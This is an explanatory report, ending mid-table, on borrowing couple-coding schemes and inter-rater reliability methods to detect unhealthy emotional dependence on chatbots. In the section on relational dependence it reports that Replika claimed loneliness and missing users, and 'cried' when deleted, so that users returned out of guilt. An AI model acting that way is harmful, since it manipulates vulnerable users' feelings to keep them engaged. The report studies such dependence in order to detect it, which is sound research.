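# Using relationship-science coding methods to detect unhealthy dependence on chatbots

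## What is being proposed, and what is unhealthy dependence on a chatbot?

Relationship scientists are psychologists and communication researchers who study how couples, friends and families get on. For about fifty years they have recorded conversations between partners and trained observers to label what the partners do, so that a claim like "this couple is hostile" rests on counts that a second observer can check. AI companies and academic researchers have recently begun running software over conversations between people and chatbots to find users who may depend on the chatbot in an unhealthy way. The proposal is that they adopt relationship science's categories where those fit, and its methods of checking in all cases.

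The proposal concerns people who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, who are a minority of chatbot users, though not a tiny one. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship, while 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use them for emotional support or advice. Some use companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where the chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character. Others confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

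### Coding a conversation

Observational coding starts with a coding scheme, a manual that defines categories of behaviour, called codes, and gives rules for assigning them to a conversation. Observers, called coders, assign each code to a stretch of talk called the unit of analysis, which may be a single turn, a fixed interval of a few seconds, a whole conversation or everything a person has ever typed to a chatbot. Coders practise on training material and then code the same recordings separately, and the researchers compare the results.

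An automated classifier does the coder's job by taking a unit of conversation and returning a label, often a yes or no for one code. Developers can train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled, or they can give a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, a written definition of the code and ask whether the text meets it. This second method is quite close to human coding because the prompt works like a very short coding manual. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the conversations from a four-week trial for emotional signals and self-disclosure, among other things.

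A small invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Two human coders independently read 100 messages that users sent to a companion chatbot. They apply one code, "exclusivity claim", to messages in which the user says that only the chatbot meets some need. They agree on 95 of the messages, which is a crude measure of inter-rater reliability, the degree to which independent coders give the same codes to the same material. After discussing the other five, they settle on 10 messages as exclusivity claims, so the prevalence of the behaviour is 10%. An LLM coder then flags 12 messages, including 8 of those 10. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

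None of these figures shows whether the code has construct validity, meaning that it captures the concept it is named after. Suppose several of the ten messages are jokes like "you're the only one who understands my spreadsheet". Both coders and the LLM may mark them by following the manual exactly. Agreement would then be high even though the jokes are not examples of the concept.

### Dependence and its neighbours

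Heavy use is the easiest part of unhealthy dependence to measure, but it is a poor guide to the other parts. A translator who keeps a chatbot open all day to check idioms uses it heavily without being unhealthily dependent on it. Fang and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 US adults completed the trial. Those who spent more time using it ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less with other people. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, not the time spent, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The heaviest user also averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the pattern may not hold for people who chat for hours. Fang and colleagues write that high usage alone cannot explain the outcomes, and they cite earlier work on video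 games in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

Attachment is an emotional bond. A widower is attached to his Replika if he has named it, enjoys telling it about his day and would be sorry to lose it. If he also plays cards with friends on Thursdays, his attachment does not seem like something anyone should detect or prevent.

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for emotional support and help managing one's feelings. For example, a nurse who vents to ChatGPT after night shifts because her friends are asleep relies on it emotionally, even though she may feel no bond with it. Nguyen and colleagues treat both attachment and emotional reliance as harmless in themselves.

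In this report, unhealthy dependence, also called emotional overreliance, means reliance on a chatbot that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. An example would be a student who has stopped calling his sister, cannot put the chatbot down at night and asks it whether he is entitled to be angry with people.

Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the chatbot. A hypothetical example is a woman who sleeps badly for weeks after the company behind her companion app closes it. Some users of a real app, Soulmate, reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems when it shut down. Nguyen and colleagues, whose Taxonomy of Relational Risks is a coding scheme for companion-chatbot conversations, distinguish harm from dependence, which concerns how a person relies on the chatbot rather than what happens as a result. They also require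 the harm to be linked to the relationship. If a man tells a chatbot about his miserable divorce, his unhappiness does not count, because the chatbot did not cause it. Harm can also occur without dependence, for instance when a chatbot upsets someone the first evening they use it.

Questionnaire designers do not always make these distinctions. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) studies a new scale for emotional bonds with AI. The scale's emotional-dependence items include both "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" and a statement about feeling sad and anxious at the thought of losing the connection. The widower would agree with the first item even when he was doing well.

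### Why no agreed threshold exists

Researchers who study decision support can test for too much reliance because they can compare a decision with the right answer. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from a computer program, for example, the doctor relied on the program too much.

Emotional support has no right answer of this kind, so an hour with Replika that leaves someone calmer can't be marked incorrect. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They instead define the threshold by the character of the reliance, using the terms "compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing". This seems the right choice for coding conversations, since a coder can look for a claim of exclusivity but not for "too much" support.

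Somebody still has to judge how many exclusive-sounding messages amount to an exclusive relationship. Exclusivity also means something different for a person who has dropped their friends than for a person who had none. The second case is common in at least one study. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) examined posts by Replika users and found that the lonely ones generally described themselves as lonely before they installed the app. The study leaves unresolved whether their reliance was a problem or the best option open to them.

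The questionnaires don't set a threshold for dependence either. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which researchers used in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, has no clinical cut-off points, so a higher score means more dependence, but no particular score classifies a person as dependent.

### Asking users directly

Most existing measurement of chatbot dependence relies on self-report, and the scales have two main ancestors.

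Some measures of chatbot dependence are adapted from research on dependence between people. To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues took the "craving" items from a nine-item scale of affective dependence and replaced the other person with a chatbot. Respondents rate how distressed they feel when separated from it and how much they need it. Researchers made a similar adaptation for a study of adolescents, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*. They removed references to romantic partners, reworked items that still sounded romantic, and had five experts review the wording. Both adaptations assume that craving a partner and craving a chatbot are the same sort of state. Applying codes developed for couples to chatbots requires a similar assumption.

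The idea of unhealthy dependence on a chatbot also draws on addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items modelled on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. They cover preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and similar symptoms. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale for Chinese college students* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 20-item scale that is based on theories of problematic internet use and covers much the same symptoms. The five-item AI Dependence Scale, which appears in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, is based on a smartphone addiction scale.

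Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, object that these instruments usually measure different kinds of reliance on a single severity scale. Someone who uses an LLM heavily to work faster and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness can get similar scores.

The LLM-D12 is an attempt to fix this. In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 statements, collected answers from 526 people in the UK and kept the 12 that performed best. Six measure instrumental dependency, or relying on the LLM for decisions and tasks ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"). The other six measure relationship dependency, or treating the LLM as a companion ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). Respondents answer on a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint. A statistical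 model with two dimensions fitted the answers far better than a model with one, although the two dimensions shared about half their variance. Tran and colleagues found the same two dimensions among 386 Spanish users. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) found them among 387 Turkish users after dropping one relationship item, the reverse-worded statement about using the LLM solely as a tool.

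Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that LLM dependency differs in kind from internet addiction, partly because the statements they had to discard resembled addiction symptoms such as losing track of time. That inference looks shaky because all seven statements that failed their first quality check were reverse-worded, as in "I spend exactly the time… I need", and reverse-worded items often confuse respondents whatever their content.

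A bigger difficulty is that the relationship items mostly measure attachment or emotional reliance, through signs such as sharing details of one's private life, feeling less alone and having a livelier social life. The widower and the nurse could both score high on these. Only the statement that the model reduces the need to talk to others comes close to describing unhealthy dependence. Yankouskaya and colleagues themselves say that dependency need not mean dysfunction, and that it remains unclear when companionship becomes dependency, particularly where the model starts to replace human relationships.

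Self-report also requires people to notice their own dependence and admit to it. Fang and colleagues mention the accuracy of such answers as a reason to classify conversations as well. But a search for emotional language could miss some of the users with the highest dependence scores. In their trial, the link between daily time spent with the chatbot and emotional dependence was somewhat stronger among people assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, than among people free to choose.

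### What young adults mean by dependence

If the scales capture what users mean by dependence, people who call themselves dependent should score high on them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and an internal newsletter for interns. Participants defined AI dependence in their own words, said whether they felt dependent and answered items from existing scales. The study compared the 74 who agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent with the other 216.

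An item counted as separating the groups only if it correlated with self-described dependence across the whole sample and the gap between the groups was both statistically significant and large (an effect size, Cohen's d, above 0.7). The researchers corrected the correlation and group-difference tests for the number of comparisons. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Item | Scale | Median, dependent | Median, others | Separated the groups? |
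|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 1–7 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Becoming fully absorbed | 1–4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Always needing chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Feeling uneasy or upset without access | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Length of a session | 1–7 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Difficulty controlling use | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Trying to cut down and failing | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Losing sleep | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | No |
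| Damage to relationships | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | No |

Apart from session length, the measures that did not separate the groups are classic signs of addiction. On most of the dependence items that did separate them, participants who described themselves as dependent still tended to disagree with the statement, but less strongly than everyone else. Milton and colleagues conclude that current scales do not match young adults' experience of dependence.

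The table may also reflect a sample with too few severe cases for the four failed items on addiction symptoms to pick up, since the typical answer to those items was the lowest available in both groups. Failed attempts to cut down could still be an excellent sign of trouble in the rare person who has them. The researchers had also reminded participants that some dependence is benign, like needing glasses to see, which probably drew in people who took "dependence" to mean something mild.

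The written answers support this reading. Participants described dependence as a combination of chronic use, a drive for efficiency and handing over learning, decisions and sometimes emotional life, and they worried about losing their own abilities. One programmer had noticed their coding skills starting to decline. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Most of this is instrumental dependency, and research on couples offers little insight into it. The exceptions were people who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to calm down, or who went to it before anyone they knew.

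### Dependence that resembles a human relationship

Laestadius and colleagues gave the early account of relational dependence in their study of Replika. They analysed 582 posts that mentioned mental health from the app's Reddit forum, written between 2017 and 2021. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the material instead of applying a fixed manual. They arrived at the category of emotional dependence, a term from research on couples that means excessive and dysfunctional attachment, together with a wish to continue the relationship even when it causes distress.

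Addiction research would cover continued use despite harm. It would not cover role-taking, in which users felt that Replika had needs of its own that they had to meet, even though many of them knew they were talking to software. One user felt guilty about neglecting Replika and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another asked the forum how to live with having deleted a Replika that "began to cry" at the news. Some put the chatbot's supposed wellbeing ahead of their own, which psychologists also see in emotionally dependent partners.

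The posts cannot show how common any of this is. The search terms selected for mental health problems, people who post on a forum may differ from other users, and most posts describe a user at only one point in time. Replika was also older and odder than today's chatbots, and tended to claim that it was alive. But its behaviour is part of the finding, because it told users that it was lonely and had missed them, and they came back partly to avoid hurting it. A coder who labelled only the users' messages would record their guilt but not the chatbot messages that prompted it.

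## How do relationship scientists turn a conversation into data?

In most studies of how couples communicate, researchers ask two partners to sit alone in a room and discuss something they disagree about for 10 to 15 minutes while a camera records them. Heyman (2001) reviewed nearly 200 studies in *Observation of Couple Conflicts* and described this as the field's standard procedure.

Johnson (2002), in *The Observation of Specific Affect in Marital Interactions*, studied discussions between spouses in 172 newlywed couples in Los Angeles. Each spouse chose a problem from a list, and husbands and wives both chose "tempers and moods" most often. Each couple discussed his topic and hers separately, because earlier research had found that partners behave differently depending on whose complaint they are discussing. An experimenter asked them to work toward a solution that satisfied them both,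 left the room, and knocked on the door exactly ten minutes later.

Johnson's coders had already practised on recordings of other couples until their results agreed well enough. They watched each discussion three times. They coded nothing the first time, which Johnson hoped would make it easier to ignore the content later and attend to how people spoke. They coded one spouse on the second viewing and the other on the third.

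Heyman lists some evidence that a staged argument can be a useful guide to a real one. Couples behave in broadly similar ways at home and in the laboratory, though they are somewhat less negative there. When researchers told couples to pretend to be happier or unhappier than they were, observers could still pick out the unhappy ones.

A single discussion is a small sample of a relationship. Heyman cites a study in which researchers recorded 14 couples twice, a week apart. Week-to-week changes in individual couples' behaviour accounted for 26% of the variance in negative behaviour and 46% of the variance in positive behaviour. Heyman suggests that one discussion may be about as informative as one item on a questionnaire.

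### The main coding schemes

Coding schemes differ most in how finely they divide a conversation. In micro-coding, a coder labels each turn or moment. In global rating, a coder watches the whole conversation and then gives each partner a score for each kind of behaviour.

The Marital Interaction Coding System (MICS) is one of the oldest micro-coding schemes. Researchers at the University of Oregon developed it in the late 1960s, after working on a scheme for families in which observers sat in people's homes and narrated what they saw into microphones. *Rapid Marital Interaction Coding System, 2nd Generation* (Heyman, Wojda and colleagues, 2015), the manual for a later scheme, describes this history. MICS has nearly 40 codes, some of which differ only slightly. For example, a proposal to do more of something, such as "let's cook at home more often", is a positive solution, while a proposal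 to do less of something, such as "let's order fewer takeaways", is a negative solution.

The Specific Affect Coding System (SPAFF) records specific emotions. Older schemes mostly sorted emotion into positive, negative and neutral, but anger and sadness may affect a marriage differently. The original SPAFF, from 1989, has five negative codes (anger, contempt, whining, sadness and fear) and five positive ones (affection, humour, interest, anticipation and joy). Coders judge each emotion from the speaker's face, voice and words together.

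Researchers have applied SPAFF by speaking turn, by five-second interval and in real time. Ha, Overbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?*, used a real-time version with 80 teenage couples in the Netherlands, which let them count the seconds each person spent in each emotion. Participants showed only about eight seconds of negative emotion in a four-and-a-half-minute discussion of a conflict, compared with four seconds when they planned a party.

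The Rapid Marital Interaction Coding System (RMICS) cuts the list to 11 codes. A coder gives each speaker's turn a single code. If a turn contains several kinds of behaviour, the coder uses the highest-ranking code, with negative codes ranked first, then positive, then neutral.

The revised version, RMICS2, has only seven codes: high- and low-intensity hostility, high- and low-intensity positivity, constructive problem discussion, dysphoric affect (sadness or dejection) and "other". Under its manual, coders divide conversations into five-second intervals, although some researchers still code by speaking turn. Much of the manual deals with borderline cases, many of which depend on tone. For example, shouting that a partner's socks drive you insane, and that the partner knows it, is coded as high-intensity hostility, while mentioning the socks for the first time in a neutral voice is coded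 as low-intensity hostility, even if the speaker still says "insane". Coders also have to allow for a couple's usual style, because some couples normally talk loudly without being hostile.

The Couples Interaction Rating System (CIRS) and the Social Support Interaction Rating System (SSIRS) use global ratings. CIRS covers how people handle a problem, and SSIRS covers emotion and support. Raters score each partner on each behaviour from 1 (absent) to 9 (strongly present). *An analysis of observation length requirements for machine understanding of human behaviors* (Nallan Chakravarthula, Baucom and colleagues, 2019) used ratings of 134 couples who were unhappy in their relationship. Three to nine people rated each behaviour in each ten-minute session, and the researchers averaged their scores.

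| Scheme | Unit of analysis | Example of a code | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICS | A single act | Positive solution | Proposing to do more of something to solve the problem |
| SPAFF | A turn, a few seconds or continuous time | Anger | Anger in the face, voice or words |
| RMICS | A speaker's turn | Distress-maintaining attribution | Explaining a problem by the partner's faults, or a kindness by circumstances |
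| RMICS2 | Five seconds, or a turn | High-intensity hostility | Contempt, threats or attacks on the partner's character |
| CIRS | A whole session | Pressure for change | Requesting, demanding or nagging for the partner to change |
| SSIRS | A whole session | Emotional support | Attending to the partner's feelings and building their confidence |

Global rating may not need much training. *Conceptual and Statistical Issues in Couples Observational Research* (Baucom, Leo and colleagues, 2017) describes studies in which people with minimal instruction rated couples on broad qualities. Their ratings of overall relationship quality accounted for about as much of couples' distress as four scores that researchers had built from the work of highly trained coders. In another study, newlyweds, long-married people and the recently divorced judged couples' distress more accurately than therapists and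 marital researchers did.

### One argument coded twice

Suppose Ruth and Colin are discussing money. The table codes each turn of their invented argument with RMICS2.

| Turn | What happens | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth says calmly that the card bill is $400 higher than last month. | Constructive problem discussion |
| 2 | Colin says the car needed new tyres. | Constructive problem discussion |
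| 3 | Ruth says irritably that he never tells her before he spends money. | Low-intensity hostility |
| 4 | Colin sneers that she is a control freak and nobody else would put up with her. | High-intensity hostility |
| 5 | Ruth says that she gets nervous whenever a bill arrives. | Low-intensity positivity |
| 6 | Colin stares at the table and doesn't answer. | Low-intensity hostility |
| 7 | Ruth suggests that they tell each other before spending more than $100. | Constructive problem discussion |
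| 8 | Colin agrees and makes a warm joke about the price of tyres. | Low-intensity positivity |

Ruth's nervousness counts as positive because RMICS2 treats disclosing a feeling as something that can bring a couple closer. The scheme classes withdrawal as hostility, so Colin's silence is coded as hostile. His last turn contains both agreement, which is neutral, and humour, which is positive, but the coder records only the humour because it ranks higher in the hierarchy. A SPAFF coder would probably mark turn 3 as anger and turn 4 as contempt, while a MICS coder would have separate codes for the criticism, the put-down and the withdrawal.

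A CIRS rater watching the same argument might give Colin a 6 for blame and a 5 for withdrawal, and Ruth a 3 for blame and a 7 for suggesting solutions.

The turn codes preserve the order of events, so they show that Colin answered a complaint with an insult and a disclosure with silence. But a count of his four turns gives the insult and the joke equal weight. A rater, by contrast, can decide that the insult dominated the conversation and score the conversation accordingly.

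However, the ratings would be much the same if Colin had opened with the insult and Ruth had complained afterwards. The same high score can also describe quite different conversations. *Three tests of the Vulnerability-Stress-Adaptation Model* used a similar nine-point scheme, the Iowa Family Interaction Rating Scales, in which a 7 means that a behaviour occurred fairly consistently or was unusually intense.

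The better method depends on what the researcher wants to know. Heyman thinks general negativity is easier to judge from a whole conversation, while micro-coding makes it easier to count how often someone blames a partner's character. The amount of talk a coder needs also depends on what is being rated. When Nallan Chakravarthula and colleagues had software estimate the CIRS and SSIRS ratings from transcripts, short or medium-length stretches were enough for positive and negative emotion, but problem-solving and low mood required much longer ones.

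### What follows what

Researchers can use turn-by-turn codes to study which behaviours tend to follow which, a method called sequence analysis. They look for patterns such as negative reciprocity, in which one partner's hostility makes the other's more likely.

In a hypothetical conversation between a couple, A and B, B speaks 200 times. B is hostile in 25 of the 50 turns that follow A's hostility and in 15 of the 150 other turns. After A's hostility, the odds that B is hostile are 25 to 25, or 1. At other times they are 15 to 135, or 1/9. Dividing 1 by 1/9 gives an odds ratio of 9. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that B was just as likely to be hostile after A's hostility as at other times.

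A simple count can't detect this. The table compares the couple with another in which both partners are hostile exactly as often.

| | B hostile after A's hostility | B hostile at other times | B hostile in total | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First couple | 25 of 50 | 15 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 9 |
| Second couple | 10 of 50 | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 1 |

In the second couple, B is hostile a fifth of the time whatever A does, perhaps because B had a bad day or is a hostile person. In the first couple, B's hostility is mostly a reaction to A, so a therapist might try to interrupt the exchange instead of treating the hostility as B's problem.

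A high odds ratio does not prove that A provoked B, though. If both partners get angry whenever they talk about one partner's mother, their hostile turns will cluster even if neither is responding to the other's tone.

The result also depends on the coding rules. In *Marital Interaction Coding System*, Heyman, Weiss and Eddy (1995) compared two versions of that system (MICS) using discussions by the same 994 couples. The newer version picked up more nonverbal emotion, and its rules produced more blame codes. It also showed stronger links between one partner's behaviour and the other's.

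Demand/withdraw is a pattern in which one partner presses for change while the other pulls away. CIRS has codes for both sides. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* measures demanding as blame plus pressure for change, and the withdrawal and avoidance codes cover the other side. A session fits the pattern if one partner scores high on the demanding codes and the other on withdrawal and avoidance, but the ratings do not show who started it.

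RMICS2 would have trouble here for a different reason. It can count both silence and shouting as hostility, so a complaint met with silence looks like negative reciprocity, just as one met with shouting does. A researcher using it could not tell which of these two problems a couple has.

### How many codes are worth having?

Despite that example, the best evidence favours short lists of codes. *Understanding the Associations Between Attachment Insecurity, Emotional Flooding, and Conflict Behaviors in Prenatal Couples* (2026) describes the choice as lumping behaviours into broad categories or splitting them into separate ones, and cites an analysis by Heyman's group that supports lumping.

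The analysis pooled RMICS data for 2,011 couples from 14 studies. Nearly half of the codes occurred less than once per discussion on average. In a ten-minute discussion, men and women each averaged more than 30 turns of constructive problem discussion and about four or five of hostility. Withdrawal occurred about once per person in every 20 discussions, and psychological abuse was even rarer.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of codes that rise and fall together across couples. They found a negative factor, made up of hostility and distress-maintaining attributions, and a non-negative factor, made up of constructive problem discussion, humour and, for women, acceptance. At least half of the ten codes had no strong link to either factor, mainly, it seems, because they were so rare. The broad categories did at least as well as any single code at tracking how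 satisfied people were with their relationships.

Two categories may still be too few, since the two factors accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the codes. Johnson also points out that factor analysis assumes one code does not rule out another, which isn't true when each stretch of talk can have only one code. For example, a turn that an RMICS coder marks as hostile cannot also be marked as sad.

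Johnson got around this by having a separate group of observers rate several emotions at once in the same newlyweds' discussions. The ratings fell into four factors. Anger and contempt formed one, humour and affection formed another, and sadness and anxiety were each separate. Heyman, Eddy and colleagues (1995), in *Factor Analysis of the Marital Interaction Coding System (MICS)*, also found four factors, using data from 995 couples. Nallan Chakravarthula and colleagues sorted 27 CIRS and SSIRS codes into four groups: problem-solving, negative, positive and dysphoric. In all three analyses, the researchers ended up with far fewer categories than the codes they started with.

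Johnson's result bears on the well-known conclusion by Gottman's group that contempt damages marriages and anger does not. If anger and contempt usually appear in the same couples, it is hard to tell which one does the damage. Johnson does not show that they are the same thing, and the 2026 study of prenatal couples argues that contempt and irritation still differ in intensity, even though both are negative. That study uses five coding categories: hostility, withdrawal, distress, problem-solving and intimacy.

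Nallan Chakravarthula, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior in Cancer-Afflicted Patient and Spouse Interactions using Speech and Language*, used RMICS2 to code conversations from 85 couples and ended up with 13,450 constructive turns, 1,369 positive ones and 176 hostile ones. They had to merge high- and low-intensity hostility because there were so few examples. A long list of codes for chatbot conversations will probably include many rare ones too.

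An AI company has far more conversations, so a code that appears in one of every 20 may still be common enough to study. Some rare codes are also worth including. A researcher who studies partner violence, for example, needs a code for psychological abuse even if it seldom appears. But a rare code should have a specific purpose, and its designers should check that it captures something a broader code would miss.

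### What couple coding has established

Heyman lists "stubborn facts", findings that have held up across coding schemes, countries and research teams. Compared with happier couples, distressed couples are more hostile and less positive. They start conversations with more hostility and stay hostile. They are more likely to return and escalate each other's hostility and less likely to hold back, so their hostile exchanges last longer. They also show more demand/withdraw, and their conflicts harm their health more.

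Baucom and colleagues identify negative reciprocity and demand/withdraw as the most consistent of these findings. Both describe how one partner's behaviour relates to the other's, so researchers have to code both partners' behaviour to measure them.

It is less clear that these behaviours cause the unhappiness. Behavioural couple therapy reduces negative behaviour and makes couples more satisfied, but Baucom and colleagues conclude there isn't enough evidence to link the two changes. Some results also conflict. For example, in the first SPAFF study, wives who showed more anger were less satisfied at the time, yet their satisfaction later improved more. Johnson thinks this may be a statistical artefact.

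The findings may not apply to every kind of relationship either. Ha and colleagues expected teenage couples who handled conflict badly to break up sooner. By the end of the study, 68 of the 80 couples had split up, but neither negative emotion during conflict nor the ability to recover from it predicted which ones.

Culture is another limit. Heyman notes that the people in these studies were mostly middle-class volunteers of European descent. Williamson (2025) argues in *Current theories and epistemologies of couple communication center White American modes of interaction* that this narrow base has also shaped the field's theories. According to one influential model, directness is essential for solving problems, and softening a complaint with affection or appealing to a partner's obligations does not work. A coding scheme built on that model could give low scores to couples for whom indirectness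 is normal and effective. Companies that code chatbot conversations from many countries would face the same risk.

Researchers also know much more about unhappy couples than about happy ones. Heyman thinks this is partly because getting an unhappy couple to argue on request in a laboratory is easier than getting a happy one to be spontaneously kind there. He warns against defining a good relationship as one without distress. Similarly, a coding scheme for chatbot conversations that contained only warning signs could not identify people whose use was doing them good.

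Heyman's main complaint is that researchers have combined codes from fine-grained schemes such as MICS in whatever way suited the study, usually without checking that the new combination was reliable or measured what they intended. One researcher might count only criticism and put-downs as "negativity", while another also counts withdrawal and disagreement. If their results differ, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the couples or the definitions.

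Only about 20% of the studies bearing on validity reported agreement between coders for the constructs they analysed. Many reported it only for the scheme as a whole, which can hide poor agreement on individual codes. When Heyman kept only constructs that at least two studies had measured identically, he found little evidence of validity for MICS, the most widely used scheme in the field, because researchers had not agreed on how to combine its codes. He doubts that the codes are meaningless, since many of the field's well-established findings came from MICS studies.

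He also quotes the methodologists Bakeman and Gottman, who warned that borrowing a coding scheme is "a little like wearing someone else's underwear". They meant that a scheme reflects its designer's theory about which behaviours matter. MICS, for instance, came from researchers who saw marriage as an exchange of rewards and punishments, a view that may not fit dependence on a chatbot.

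## How do coders show that their codes are reliable?

With any scheme, researchers need evidence that a code describes the couple and doesn't just reflect who did the coding. They can get some of that evidence by having coders work separately and comparing their results, but coders usually need weeks or months of training before they agree well enough.

### Training and checking coders

The study of Dutch teenage couples by Ha and colleagues shows the usual routine. The first author spent four months training observers to use a ten-code version of SPAFF, until they reached at least 75% agreement and a kappa of .65. Kappa measures agreement and corrects for matches that happen by chance (its formula appears below). The observers also had to reach 80% agreement when the comparison accounted for how long each emotion lasted.

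Once the real coding began, two or three people coded 30% of the sessions, and the coders did not know which sessions these were. Coders may take more care over a recording if they know someone will check it, and the agreement figure would then overstate how reliable the rest of the data is. The 30% share is fairly generous, as *Evaluating in the Real-World Educational Intervention to Improve Interference Control*, a study of children with autism, reports that recent observational research mostly uses 10 to 20%.

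Coders can also change how they apply a code over the months, which researchers call coder drift. For example, someone who has watched fifty hostile couples may stop noticing mild sarcasm. Ha and colleagues held weekly recalibration training to limit this, and the first author checked the codes for three more interactions each week. Agreement averaged 81% over the study, with a kappa of .77, and was 94% on the comparison that accounted for duration.

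Other teams train and test their coders in different ways. In *Three tests of the Vulnerability-Stress-Adaptation Model*, 16 coders trained for ten hours a week for three months. They then had to pass written and viewing tests with 80% accuracy, measured against the scheme developers' scores, and continued training for two hours a week. *Does Being In-Person Matter?*, a study of families, relied largely on upper-year undergraduates, who trained for 40 to 50 hours. Before moving on, they had to stay above a set level of agreement with one another and with pre-rated videos for two or three weeks.

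Comparing coders with a fixed set of answers can reveal a change in coding that the whole team shares, which comparing them only with each other would miss. Suppose a team meets every week, and over six months all its members come to treat sighing as contempt. They would still agree with each other, but the change would show up if they recoded a recording the team had scored before the study began. In a related check, the autism study's main observer coded 23 sessions a second time, and a second observer coded another 23.

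When agreement falls, researchers need to find out which codes are responsible. The tutorial *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research* recommends an agreement matrix, a table with one coder's codes in the rows and the other's in the columns, so that matches fall on the diagonal. If the second coder marks 30 turns "hostile" that the first marked "constructive", and the reverse happens only twice, the second coder has probably started to apply "hostile" more readily. The trainer can then go over that distinction with them.

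### Four measures of agreement

| Statistic | Formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Matching units ÷ all units coded | Quick checks in training, when all the codes are fairly common |
| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe) | Two coders who each put every unit in a category |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (Do ÷ De) | Two or more coders, missing codes, categories or ordered scores |
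| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Vcases ÷ (Vcases + Vcoders + Verror) | Numerical ratings of a whole session, or counts per session |

In the formula for kappa, Po is the observed proportion of agreement. Pe is the proportion expected if the two coders assigned codes at random, with each coder using each code as often as they actually did. Researchers calculate Pe by multiplying the two coders' rates of use for each code and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

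Suppose a second coder labels the same eight turns of Ruth and Colin's earlier argument about money. This coder labels Ruth's irritable complaint in turn 3 as constructive problem discussion and Colin's silence in turn 6 as dejection. The first coder had labeled both as low-intensity hostility. The coders agree on the other six turns, so Po is 6 ÷ 8, or .75.

The first coder used "constructive problem discussion" for three turns and the second used it for four, so the expected agreement on that code is 3/8 × 4/8, or 12/64. High-intensity hostility adds 1/8 × 1/8, and low-intensity positivity adds 2/8 × 2/8. The remaining codes add nothing because at least one coder never used them. Pe is therefore 17/64, or about .27, and kappa is (.75 − .27) ÷ (1 − .27), or .66. Coders who disagreed on a quarter of the turns in this way would narrowly pass Ha and colleagues' main test, though a real test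 would need far more than eight turns.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the coders disagreed with how much disagreement would result from pooling everyone's codes and pairing them at random. Because alpha works with pairs of codes, it can handle a study in which three people coded some conversations and only two coded others. Researchers can also count some disagreements as worse than others. For example, they might treat confusing low- with high-intensity hostility as a smaller error than confusing hostility with affection.

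Coders use the ICC for numerical ratings, such as the nine-point CIRS ratings. It divides the variance in the ratings into three parts: real differences between the cases (Vcases), differences in how high coders score overall (Vcoders) and what is left over (Verror). *Does Being In-Person Matter?* required an ICC above .60, which it described as good to excellent. That threshold still allows up to 40% of the variance to come from something other than real differences between the families.

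There are several versions of the ICC, and they can give different results for the same ratings. Suppose one coder rates three couples 1, 4 and 7 for blame, and another rates them 3, 6 and 9. The coders put the couples in the same order with the same gaps, so a version that leaves out Vcoders gives a perfect 1. The version in the table gives .82 because the second coder is always two points harsher. A researcher who only wants to know whether blame goes with unhappiness can ignore this difference. It matters if someone plans to act on every score above 5, because the first coder would pick out one couple and the second would pick out two.

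### When the code is rare

Most codes for couples are rare, and percent agreement is a poor measure of reliability for rare codes. The table shows two made-up checks in which a pair of coders searches 1,000 turns for one behaviour.

| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark the turn | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
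| Neither marks it | 970 | 490 |
| Percent agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 96.08% | 50% |
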